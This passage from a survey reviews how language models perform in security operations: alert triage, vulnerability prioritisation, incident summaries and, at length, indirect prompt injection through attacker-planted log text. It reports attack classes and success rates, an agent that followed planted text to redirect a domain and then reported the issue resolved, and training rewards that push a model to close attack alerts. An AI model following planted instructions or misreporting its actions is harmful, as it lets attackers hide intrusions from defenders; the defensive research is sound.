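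Both models caught all ten attacks in this format, but the scoring makes that easy. A model gets credit for an attack if it flags any chunk of the log, while each harmless chunk it flags counts as a separate error. If a log has five chunks, a model that flags 80% of chunks at random will catch the attack more than 99.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect detection is therefore almost no evidence of good judgment. GPT-5's is stronger evidence, but it comes from only ten attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of three attacks when it read the original, unprocessed logs.

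### Ordinary classifiers and production alerts

Simpler software has outscored language models on at least one test besides ALERT-BENCH, where two detection rules beat GPT-4.1. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the research institute Ai2 on 178 alerts that people had labeled by hand. Several of the models found most of the true positives, but a linear support vector machine had the best F1 score. This is an old kind of classifier that adds up weighted features of an alert and needs very little computing power.

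Such a classifier needs labeled examples, and a new attack may look nothing like them. A language model can start without any. Tsegai and colleagues left trained classifiers out of their comparison for this reason. The reason is fair, but the comparison then lacked a simple baseline that could have revealed the two-rule shortcut.

Rieger and colleagues also asked the language models to rate each alert as low, medium, high or critical, and the models did much worse at this. Some gave a high rating to most of the serious alerts, but also to many minor ones. A SOC that sorted its queue by these ratings would find many minor alerts near the top.

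*CORTEX*, from September 2025, uses the most realistic data of any test here. It draws on several thousand investigations from companies' SOCs, including suspicious logins, new accounts and changes to access rights. The team compared its group of agents with a single agent that had the same tools. The group had an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for the single agent, and a reported false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9%. The group took longer, with a median of 152 seconds per alert compared with 45 for the single agent.

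The comparison suggests that dividing the work among agents can help, but the paper leaves out most of what a SOC would need to know before relying on the system, including the miss rate, the name of the underlying model and the size of the test set. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a company in this market.

Even the false-positive rate of 14.2% is unclear. The paper says it was "computed on non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth". Taken literally, that would mean about one in seven closed alerts needed action. The authors probably meant the usual definition, the share of harmless alerts that the system escalated, but the two readings have opposite implications for silent errors.

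### A late-2026 model

Most of these tests use models that were a year or more old by late 2026. The exception is *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini 4 in November. Canale simulated the network of a large cloud company, with 26 types of attack and much harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Detection software reduced a day and a half of events to 114 alerts. The model received each alert with up to 25 related events and records of who owned the accounts and machines.

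Gemini 4 closed 44 of the 49 false alarms. It also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of a scored attack, a miss rate of 36%. Because an attack can raise several alerts, Canale counted the attacks that had no alerts left in the analysts' queue. Of the 39 detected attacks, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12, and a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, did so for 17.

Neither model cited an event that wasn't in its input, so these errors did not come from invented evidence. Letting Gemini 4 search for more evidence reduced the number of attacks it missed from 12 to nine, but increased the number of false alarms it escalated from five to 14. Canale ran the model at a low reasoning setting, and it might do better at a higher one.

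The software around the model made a larger difference. In a second design, Canale improved the detection stage and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Across three simulated networks, the detection stage caught 127 attacks. Only 25 of them depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it lost none of those. The model still closed 109 alerts that contained attack activity, but each attack had raised another alert that reached an analyst. On three new networks, the same design lost four attacks.

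Canale also found that training can make a model more likely to close attack alerts. Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to triage alerts using labeled examples that left out ten types of attack. The trained model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from those types. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised the share to between 43% and 86% in six runs. A second round of training on the labeled examples instead lowered the share to 13%.

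The reward may explain the result. The model earned one point for closing a harmless alert and lost one for closing an attack. Sending an alert to review earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If *p* is the chance of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and review earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. Under the cost rule, if a miss costs $100,000, that threshold would be one in 3,200. Canale could not confirm that the model had learned this incentive, and raising the penalty for closing an attack gave mixed results.

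### Why the results differ

| Test | Model | Source of evidence | Attacks missed | Harmless cases not closed |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, best of five approaches | Model searches the SIEM | 91 of 225 alerts | 1 of 1,022 alerts |
| Canale | Gemini 4, first design | Up to 25 events supplied | 21 of 59 alerts | 5 of 49 alerts |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, full procedure | Model picks from set queries | 0 of 100 runs | 100 of 100 runs |
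| Jajodia and colleagues | GPT-5 | Packet recording supplied | 3 of 55 alerts | 0 of 80 alerts |
| Anand and colleagues | GPT-5, processed logs | Log lines supplied | 0 of 10 attacks | 15 of 166 chunks |

Supplying the evidence clearly helps, because the model can't be misled by a search that returns nothing if it doesn't have to search. But Gemini 4 was also given the evidence and still missed more than a third of the attack alerts. Much of the difference is probably due to the attacks, since a flood of traffic looks wrong to anyone who opens the recording, while each step of Canale's attacks could pass for an engineer's ordinary work.

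The age of the model matters too. On SIABench, GPT-5 made far fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five downloadable models, the miss rate ranged from zero with Gemma 4 31B to 91% with Llama 3.1 8B. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss missed 39%, a concern for SOCs that, like the university's, have to keep their data in-house. It's still unclear how much newer models help, though. None of these studies ran Gemini 4 on ALERT-BENCH or SIABench, so the effect of a better model can't be separated from that of an easier test.

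The ratio of attacks to harmless alerts greatly affects the workload but has less effect on the miss rate, since a model usually judges one alert at a time. GPT-5 escalated none of SIABench's 80 harmless alerts, but with so small a sample, the true rate at which it escalates harmless alerts could be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 alerts and ten attacks would have about 370 needless escalations.

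Some tests contain no harmless cases. Elastic's 21 security tasks all concern one real intrusion, so a model that labels every case malicious would always get the basic verdict right. Elastic does cap the score of any answer that lacks the required tool calls, which is a sensible guard against made-up verdicts.

Realism is the hardest problem to fix. When researchers stage the attacks, they know which alerts are real attacks, but simulated employees rarely do the odd, legitimate things that cause many false alarms in real companies. ALERT-BENCH also lacks records of planned maintenance and of each machine's purpose, the kind of record that identified the Nessus server. Data from a working SOC includes all of this, but analysts supply the labels, so any attack they missed is labeled harmless.

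Canale tested the detection software on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had played the intruders. The testers' logins looked much like the millions of ordinary first-time logins. The software found the intruders only once within the limit on false alarms, so there was almost nothing for a language model to triage.

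## Tests of models that rank vulnerabilities and draft incident reports

In vulnerability rankings and incident reports, a silent error is a dangerous flaw ranked too low or an important fact left out.

### Four ways to judge a vulnerability

Each publicly known vulnerability has an identifier, called a CVE number, and a record in public databases. The US National Vulnerability Database added 16,255 vulnerabilities in the first three months of 2026, about 180 a day, according to *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026). To decide which vulnerabilities matter, security teams commonly use four public systems, each designed to answer a different question.

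| System | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How severe is the flaw? | A score from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | How likely are attackers to exploit it in the next 30 days? | A probability from 0 to 1 |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | How quickly should this organization act? | One of four actions |
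| KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog) | Have attackers already exploited it? | Listed or not listed |

CVSS combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it allows. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. In version 3.1, a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, with no login and no help from a user, gets 3.89 points for ease. If it also gives the attacker full control of the affected software's data and operation, it gets 5.87 points for damage. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Thousands of flaws fit this description and get the same score.

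EPSS uses a machine-learning model trained on past attacks. Its inputs include published attack code and activity recorded by sensors, and its scores change daily. A low score can still matter if a flaw stays unfixed. A 1% chance of exploitation in each 30-day period adds up to about 11% over a year.

SSVC is a decision tree developed at Carnegie Mellon University and adapted by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions:

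- Is there public attack code, or are attackers already using the flaw?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control?
- How badly would it harm the organization's mission or people's wellbeing?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" both mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, but "Track*" also means monitoring it more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

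CISA also runs the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. A listing is strong evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but a flaw's absence from the catalog is only weak evidence that they haven't, and the listing date can be later than the first attack.

The systems often disagree because they measure different things. Hellsten and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Koscinski and others that applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own exploitability index to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. A language model could therefore reproduce one system's ratings perfectly and still predict poorly what attackers will do.

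### Language models and SSVC decisions

SSVC takes time because a person has to answer the questions for each flaw. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could answer them instead. They gave 384 real vulnerabilities to four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Each model received the public information about a vulnerability and a description of an imaginary employer, either a national power company, a supermarket chain or a small-town leisure center. The team tried twelve styles of instruction and ran each combination three times, for 165,888 queries in total.

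The models answered the four questions, and a program ran their answers through the decision tree. The correct answers to three of the questions came from CISA's published labels. CISA can't know how much a flaw matters to a particular organization, so the researchers based the fourth answer on the imaginary employer.

Gemini had the best score on every question. Its best F1 scores were 0.79 on whether attackers were exploiting the flaw, about 0.65 on automation and on technical impact, and 0.43 on harm to the mission. The input included information about known exploits, so answering the first question was partly a matter of reading the input.

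Agreement on the final decision was poor. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the power company, the four models scored between 0.06 and 0.10. DeepSeek did better on a version of the measure that gives partial credit for near misses, because its wrong answers were often only one level away from CISA's.

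All four models rated vulnerabilities too high more often than too low. Gemini had the best overall results and was the only model with more correct decisions than over-ratings, about 22,200 against 11,900. But it also rated more vulnerabilities too low than any other model. Under-rating a vulnerability is a more obvious way to cause a silent error than over-rating one.

Some of the disagreement may come from the labels rather than from model errors. For the power company, the answer key rates every flaw as highly damaging to the mission. A flaw in the software behind the company's job listings is unlikely to cut off the country's electricity, so a lower rating would be defensible. CISA's labels are also one organization's judgments. Even for CVSS, which has detailed rules, a survey of 196 professional users found that people rated the same flaw differently from one another and from their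 own earlier ratings, as Hellsten and colleagues note.

The models are a bigger limitation. Al Haddad and colleagues chose mostly cheap ones to save money, and all four were at least 22 months old by December 2026, so their kappa scores are weak evidence about current models. The difficulty with the fourth question may persist with newer models, because even a better model lacks information about what an organization depends on unless someone provides it.

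### What other ranking studies measure

*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 23 studies. Nine covered scoring the severity of a known flaw, and seven covered deciding which flaws to fix first. Excluding two studies that were mainly about repairing software, the counts are eight and five.

The results are best for severity, partly because a CVSS score follows from a short list of properties that the public description often mentions. A model that predicts the score accurately has learned to apply the scoring rules, which saves work but adds no information about which flaws attackers will exploit. The review rates language models as competitive with EPSS at predicting exploitation, but not clearly better.

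The age of the vulnerabilities in a test can also distort the results. A model may have read about a famous vulnerability, and the attacks that followed, during its training. A test on old vulnerabilities would then measure memory as well as judgment. To avoid this, one 2026 study in the review tested models on flaws published after their training data ended. It found that performance could be higher on the newer flaws, so memory can't fully explain the results. The newer records may have been easier to classify. Ullah and colleagues conclude that a result from one period may not hold in the next.

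The review also found no study that measured whether a model's ranking or explanation changed an analyst's decision. Only seven of the 23 studies had published their code, data or prompts. The review isn't complete, since it leaves out *Prompting the Priorities*, but that study didn't measure the effect on analysts' decisions either.

### Over-rating with a fixed patching budget

A team works down its ranking until it runs out of time. If attackers later exploit a flaw the team didn't reach, the ranking has caused a silent error. This error is somewhat easier to discover than a wrongly closed alert, because the flaw stays on the list and its EPSS score may rise. CISA may also add the flaw to the catalog, but only after attackers have started using it.

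Over-rating vulnerabilities can have the same effect as under-rating them when the patching budget is fixed, even though it seems safer. Suppose a company can patch 20 of its 400 open vulnerabilities this month, and attackers will exploit two of the 400. The company asks three hypothetical models which vulnerabilities need urgent action and patches only those, choosing 20 at random if a model flags more than 20.

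| Model | Flaws rated urgent | Exploited flaws among them | Exploited flaws patched, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Misses one | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Over-rates | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |

The third model never rates an exploited flaw too low, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only under-ratings. But the team can patch only one in ten of the flaws it marks as urgent, so there is an 81% chance that both exploited flaws stay open. The second model misses one of the two exploited flaws but still protects the company five times as well.

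A model could plausibly rate half of all vulnerabilities as urgent. In the power company scenario, Al Haddad and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1 sometimes put more vulnerabilities in "Act" and "Attend" than in the two lower categories.

The labels would be less of a problem if the team had a good way to rank flaws with the same rating. It could use EPSS, or check which affected machines are reachable from the internet. Otherwise, the order probably depends on something irrelevant, such as the date or the CVE number.

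### CVSS and EPSS on the same budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo compared CVSS and EPSS scores taken 30 days after each vulnerability's publication. They selected the top 5% of vulnerabilities under each system and counted how many entered the KEV catalog in the following 180 days. They tested no language models, but their results are a useful baseline for any model meant to rank vulnerabilities.

| | March 17 to December 31, 2025 | January to March 2026 |
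|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places in the top 5% | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to the KEV catalog | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40 in 2025, so both scores helped, and EPSS helped much more. EPSS caught 16 and missed 24, or 60%. Selecting 10% instead of 5% would have raised the number it caught only to 20. In early 2026 the two scores performed almost equally, but 11 cases are too few to show that EPSS had lost its advantage.

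Because of ties, CVSS scores alone couldn't determine most of the list. In the 2025 group, 241 vulnerabilities scored above 9.8, and another 3,743 scored exactly 9.8, with only 1,678 places left for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by publication date, oldest first. Six of the tied vulnerabilities later entered the catalog, and this method put two of them on the list. A different choice among the tied vulnerabilities could have produced a CVSS total anywhere from three to nine, still well below the 16 for EPSS.

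In the 2026 group, the date rule filled the last place with a flaw published on February 11. Another flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, published on March 11, missed the cutoff and later entered the catalog. Hundreds of flaws that made the list had the same score. A language model that uses SSVC's four categories would produce even larger ties, because CVSS scores can take up to 101 values.

Whether a flaw makes the list can also depend on who scored it. CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 a week after publication, based on an assessment from outside the National Vulnerability Database. By day 30, the database had published its own score of 8.8, which was below the cutoff. Over the same three weeks, the flaw's EPSS score rose from 0.035 to 0.638. CISA added it to the catalog in March 2026. A model given only the newer CVSS score could have ranked the flaw lower just as the risk of attack was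 rising.

The comparison probably misses much of the danger because it starts 30 days after publication. In the 2025 group, 92 vulnerabilities were already in the catalog by then, 70 of them within a week, compared with the 40 in the test. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ranked the flaws on day seven instead, EPSS caught 23 of 60 later entries and CVSS caught 14. However good the model, a monthly ranking would be too late for many of the flaws that attackers adopt fastest.

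Neither score reflects whether a company uses the affected software. A language model could help by comparing the vulnerability record with the company's inventory. Researchers would need to test it directly on that task, allowing each method the same number of patches. Close agreement with published scores wouldn't show that the model had improved the choice of what to patch.

### Automatic and assisted incident summaries

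A practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said analysts spent much of their time filling in templates and writing summaries. Some teams had tried using language models to write reports for this reason.

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, compared incident summaries written by a model alone with summaries written by an analyst working with the model. The fully automatic summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors, while the assisted ones were more reliable.

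The study is from 2025, and newer models may write better summaries. Its result supports keeping an analyst involved, but the benefit probably depends on what the analyst already knows. An analyst who investigated the incident can notice that the draft doesn't mention the payroll server, but one who has seen only the draft has no reason to think of it. If a model both investigates the incident and writes the report, the reviewer may know only what the draft says.

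### Why omissions are hard to notice

Suppose an attacker reached three machines. A draft report lists all three and wrongly adds a fourth. The response team spends a few hours examining the fourth machine, finds nothing and corrects the report.

Another draft lists only two of the three machines. A careful reviewer can check every sentence against the logs and find no mistake. To discover the third machine, the reviewer would have to search the logs for activity the draft doesn't mention, which means repeating much of the investigation that the draft was supposed to save. Until someone does, the attacker still has access to the third machine, even after the team cleans the other two.

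Readers also expect a summary to leave things out. The Nessus scan that Moosmann and colleagues showed to analysts produced 2,034 log entries, and a useful report on it might mention three or four facts. An omission therefore doesn't look like a mistake, and a short, fluent report can seem complete. An attacker could exploit this by planting instructions in the logs for the model to leave something out.

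For the same reason, researchers can measure harmful omissions only against a list of the facts that a particular report must contain, not by counting everything that is missing. Someone who knows the incident and hasn't seen the draft must write the list. In a staged attack, the testers can write it in advance because they know every machine they entered.

### DeepFaith and the measurement of false statements

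*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, July 2026) cites Kramer and colleagues' findings as a reason to control what a model writes. In DeepFaith, a separate detection system, rather than the language model, investigates and collects the evidence: the likely stage of the attack, the main events, their times and the reason for the recommended response. DeepFaith turns this evidence into short text fields and instructs the model to write a report from them alone.

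A program then splits the report into individual claims and looks for each one in the evidence. The share of claims with support is the faithfulness score:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the report

If the score is below 0.8, the model writes the report again. In a test network with staged attacks, reports from DeepFaith had an average faithfulness of 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same model without these controls. The drop in unsupported claims from 32% to 8% is the same result, since every claim counts as either supported or unsupported.

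The model was LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, so the improvement over a current model may be smaller. The scoring may also be unreliable. A program that copied the evidence into fixed templates produced reports that scored only 0.72, although copied evidence should nearly always have support. The matching step may have rejected some true statements because their wording differed.

Faithfulness doesn't measure omission. A report that correctly mentions four of the ten facts in the evidence scores a perfect 1.0, because all four claims have support. It gets that score even if one of the missing facts is the name of a compromised server. Removing a doubtful claim can only help the score, and DeepFaith also limits reports to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

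Phan and colleagues did measure omissions separately. They checked 200 reports for missing critical evidence and calculated a coverage ratio:

coverage = evidence facts that appear in the report / all evidence facts

In the imaginary case, coverage would be 0.4. DeepFaith reportedly had better coverage than the other methods. Both measures are necessary. The template reports, for example, had the fewest invented events, at 5.2%, but missed critical evidence in 22.5% of cases.

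DeepFaith uses only the faithfulness score to decide whether to accept a report. A draft with poor coverage can pass, and so can one in which a fifth of the claims have no support. In the paper's main example, an attacker steals passwords on a workstation and uses them to run commands on a database server. DeepFaith accepts a report on this attack with a score of 0.83. A report that described the workstation correctly but never mentioned the database server could have scored 1.0.

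Requiring a minimum coverage score would catch that omission, because the connection to the server is in the evidence. But coverage compares the report only with the evidence supplied to the model, so a report could get a full score and still leave out a machine that the detection system had missed.

### Models that grade reports

Another approach is to have a language model review the finished report. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, built a grading system called MESSALA at Panasonic. They first drew up a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Its items include whether the report identifies the affected systems, whether the investigator looked at related alerts from around the same time, and whether evidence supports each conclusion.

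MESSALA grades each item of the report twice, once with a quick overall judgment and once by breaking the item into points specific to that report, such as whether unusual traffic occurred at the same time as the maintenance that supposedly explains it. The system then combines the two assessments into a score from one to five with written feedback. Okada and colleagues found that its scores were closer to those of veteran practitioners than earlier automatic methods' scores were.

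Agreement with veterans is a reasonable goal, even though veterans don't always agree with each other. During the checklist's development, two experienced people applied it to ten real reports. They agreed on whether the report met the requirement for just over 60% of the items. The researchers then clarified the wording where the two had differed most.

The checklist checks for omissions more directly than a faithfulness score does. MESSALA can flag a report that has no impact assessment or never explains why the analyst ruled out an attack. But it grades the report without seeing the logs. If a report names two affected machines and omits a third, MESSALA can confirm that the section on affected systems exists but can't detect the omission. It also can't reliably catch false statements unless they contradict something else in the report.

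| Measure | Detects false statements | Detects omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, Phan and colleagues | Yes, if they conflict with or go beyond the supplied evidence | No |
| Coverage, Phan and colleagues | No | Yes, if the missing fact is in the supplied evidence |
| Checklist grade, Okada and colleagues | Only if the report is inconsistent or implausible | Missing types of information, but not specific missing facts |

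The practitioners wanted reports to state what the analyst had examined and where the investigation stopped. This could make omissions easier to find without a grading model. Software can add much of this information automatically by listing the log systems the model searched, the time period covered and any searches that failed. If the list shows that nobody searched the database server's logs, a reviewer knows to check them.

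## Experiments in which attackers plant text for the model

Much of what a SOC records about an attack comes from the attacker. A web server's log stores the addresses that visitors request, and a login system's log stores the usernames that people try, so an attacker can put a message in either one. If a language model reads the log, the message is in the same input as the SOC's own instructions, and models don't reliably tell the two apart. Researchers call this kind of planted text indirect prompt injection.

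A model that reads a note in the logs vouching for an intruder may treat it as true and close the alert, whereas a human analyst who found the note would become more suspicious.

Attackers can also plant text in other material that models read. *SecureCAI* (2026) lists emails and malware code. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) adds the outside threat intelligence services that triage agents routinely consult. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the DEF CON security conference, lists possible harms beyond a wrong verdict: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analysis that never reaches a conclusion, and misuse of the agent's own tools.

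### What the attacker knows and controls

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how planted text changes a model's verdicts. They assumed an outsider who can send traffic to an organization's public services but has no password and no access to its internal network. The outsider can't change log entries once the SIEM has stored them, and knows that a language model reads the logs at some point but not what instructions it has. Almost anyone on the internet could meet these conditions.

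The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, on labeling log entries, summarizing them and recommending responses. For each task, they generated 200 artificial entries, 120 representing attacks such as password guessing and 80 representing harmless activity. They planted text in every malicious entry. The text took one of four forms: direct commands to ignore instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the system's own formatting, and commands disguised as encoded data.

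The table shows how often each class succeeded when the model had no defenses. Success meant a "benign" label, a summary that hid the attack or followed the planted text, or advice to take no action.

| Class of planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct command | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
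| Disguised command | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The crude commands failed almost completely, but the model labeled 82 of 120 malicious entries harmless when the planted text falsely claimed authority. The study gives no results for the same entries without planted text, so the effect of that text isn't certain. But the model never labeled an entry harmless when the planted text was a direct or disguised command, so the attacks were probably easy to recognize, and the false claims of authority probably caused most of the misses.

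Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from older research on planted text. It predicted that direct commands would hide 92% of the attacks from an undefended model, but they actually hid none. Developers have trained models against the best-known commands, so a SOC that tests its system only with those will get a falsely reassuring result.

### Manipulated summaries rarely give a verdict

When attackers imitated formatting and no defenses were in place, 96% of summaries were manipulated, but the study counted no explicit "benign" labels among them. Instead of giving a verdict, a model that writes free text can leave out the attack, describe it mildly or conclude that nobody needs to act. Software that looks for a "benign" verdict would miss all three.

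A simple word search might catch more cases than the paper reports. The one manipulated summary that the paper prints describes the entry as "benign", so the count probably covers only formal labels. A word search would still miss any summary that hides an attack by leaving it out.

A more useful check compares the summary with the alert. Software can confirm that the summary mentions the detection rule that fired, the machine involved and the severity, because the SOC's own systems supply all three. If one is missing, the software can add it or send the alert to an analyst. This wouldn't catch a summary that mentions the rule and then dismisses it, but it would make complete omission harder.

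### What the defenses achieved

Pandey and Bhujang compared the undefended model with three defenses. The first marks where each log field begins and ends and tells the model that the contents are data, not instructions. The second adds a program that removes suspicious keywords. The third uses the marked fields without keyword removal and restricts the model's answer to a fixed list.

An attacker would choose the class that works best, so the table gives the highest success rate for each task, followed by the study's average over all classes and tasks.

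| Defense | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Marked fields | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields, keyword removal | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields, fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the danger because half of the attack classes rarely worked even against the undefended model. For false authority and imitated formatting alone, the average success rate falls from about 51% with no defense to 24% with fixed answers.

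Fixed answers have the lowest average attack success rate, but on labels they did worse than marked fields alone. False authority succeeded 33% of the time with them and 15% without. With 120 entries in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model has already read the false claim when it answers, and that a forced choice makes it more likely to follow the claim. They didn't test this explanation, nor did they combine keyword removal with fixed answers, which might have worked better than either alone.

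The experiment used one small, old model and artificial logs. Real logging software cuts off or rewrites some text, which could weaken or strengthen an attack. The model also had no tools, and the attacker couldn't see its answers and try again. The study doesn't report how often the defenses led the model to flag harmless entries, so their effect on review load is unknown.

### Newer models and agents with tools

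*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 as agents that read cloud logs and fix faults. Shah gave them 32 log entries or similar records with planted commands, and ran each five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. In one version, the agents could fix problems themselves, and in another, Shah told them to report their findings and not to run any fixes.

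| Model | Ran the planted command when allowed to fix problems | Ran it when told only to report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model matters, and one added instruction stopped nearly all the planted commands for every model except Llama. But Shah didn't measure whether the reports were accurate. An agent could run none of the planted commands and still repeat the attacker's explanation in its report, which would be enough to cause a silent error in triage.

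Flagging planted text didn't fully protect a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran other risky commands in 31 trials. It ran no risky commands in 50 trials on harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it.

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) found much higher success rates. The benchmark tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. Without defenses, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. This isn't a miss rate, because it covers attempts to cause false alarms, extract information and take over the output as well as attempts to hide an attack. It does show that planted text isn't a problem only for small or old models.

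SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a demonstration at DEF CON in August 2026. Researchers at the startup Tenet planted text in a firewall's log by sending requests that the firewall blocked and recorded. When someone asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review the log, the agent followed the planted text in nine out of ten attempts. It used its tools to redirect the organization's web domain and reported the problem as resolved.

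Tenet sells protection against this kind of attack, and its test was not a real intrusion. But the result is a reason for caution about Claude's low rates in Shah's test, because Shah used a fixed set of planted texts and a real attacker can keep changing the text until it works. The demonstration also shows that blocking a request doesn't make its log entry safe for a model to read.

None of these tests measured how often a model released in late 2026 closes real alerts because of planted text.

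### Defenses on the model's input

Commercial filters that scan text for planted instructions caught almost none of the attacks in logs. In Shah's test, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI also caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Amazon's filter didn't inspect the results of an agent's searches.

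The filters did detect the same planted text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. A SOC might therefore detect more planted text by filtering each field separately before assembling the log entry, although Shah didn't test this. However, Karanjai and colleagues built an attack to evade filters that examine one entry at a time, and it succeeded 76.4% of the time. A SOC would therefore need to check both the separate fields and the complete input.

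Gazani and colleagues propose filtering in two stages. First, fixed rules in the SIEM limit the length of each field, remove known patterns and store suspicious text separately. A language model then checks the remaining text for attempts to change its instructions. The fixed rules are fast and predictable but miss unfamiliar wording. The model can recognize new wording, but planted text could also mislead it during the check.

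Their design also shows blocked attempts on the analysts' dashboard. This matters because planted text is itself evidence of an attack, since ordinary visitors have little reason to address a SOC's language model. A filter that deletes the text and passes on a clean entry removes one of the best reasons for the model to escalate.

The cost rule supports escalating these alerts even if the filter is often wrong. Attackers could exploit this policy by sending thousands of requests containing planted text to fill the queue. Grouping alerts with the same source or similar text would limit the extra work.

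The safest input contains no text written by the attacker. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), an analysis of Mac malware with planted text, advises developers to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model. Software could instead give the model the name of the detection rule, the number of failed requests and the times. That would probably be enough to recognize the noisy web scans in ALERT-BENCH, but not to recognize a lone malicious request whose web address is the only evidence. For such alerts, the SOC has to let the model read the attacker's text or give the alert to a person.

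Sending the model more logs at once isn't a dependable defense. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models that summarized security logs. When one entry in a batch of ten contained planted text, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With 50 entries, it never succeeded, even though the planted text reached the model every time. The attack was meant to insert a false contact address, so the test didn't measure whether the models missed real attacks. The result is still worrying for triage, because an agent that narrows its search to one machine and a few minutes often produces a small batch.

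In larger batches, the software sometimes didn't retrieve the entry with the planted text. The attack then failed only because the model never saw the text. A test should record whether the planted text reached the model, because otherwise a retrieval failure can be mistaken for the model resisting the attack.

### Defenses on the model's output and powers

Output checks work best against actions that are obviously dangerous. Shah recommends giving agents only the tools they need, requiring a person to approve any change, and blocking the riskiest commands automatically. For example, an agent that can only read logs can't redirect a domain, whatever instructions an attacker plants.

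These limits do much less to prevent silent errors, because closing an alert looks like an ordinary decision. For example, the output check that Gazani and colleagues describe accepts only answers that name an approved action: blocking an address, deleting a file, stopping a program, or doing nothing. If planted text leads the model to classify an attack as harmless, an answer of "do nothing" still passes the check.

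A SOC could require approval before closing an alert, at least for serious alerts. This gives up some of the time saved by automatic closure, and it protects the SOC only if reviewers examine the evidence, since people sometimes accept a model's wrong verdict.

As another control, Pandey and Bhujang propose that the model cite the specific fields that support a verdict of harmless. Software could then check who wrote those fields. In the port-scanning case from the European SOC, the asset database identified the source as a Nessus server, and an outside attacker normally can't edit that database. A statement in the log that a scan had approval would not count, because the person scanning could have written it. The software would send the alert to an analyst unless a trusted record confirmed the claim.

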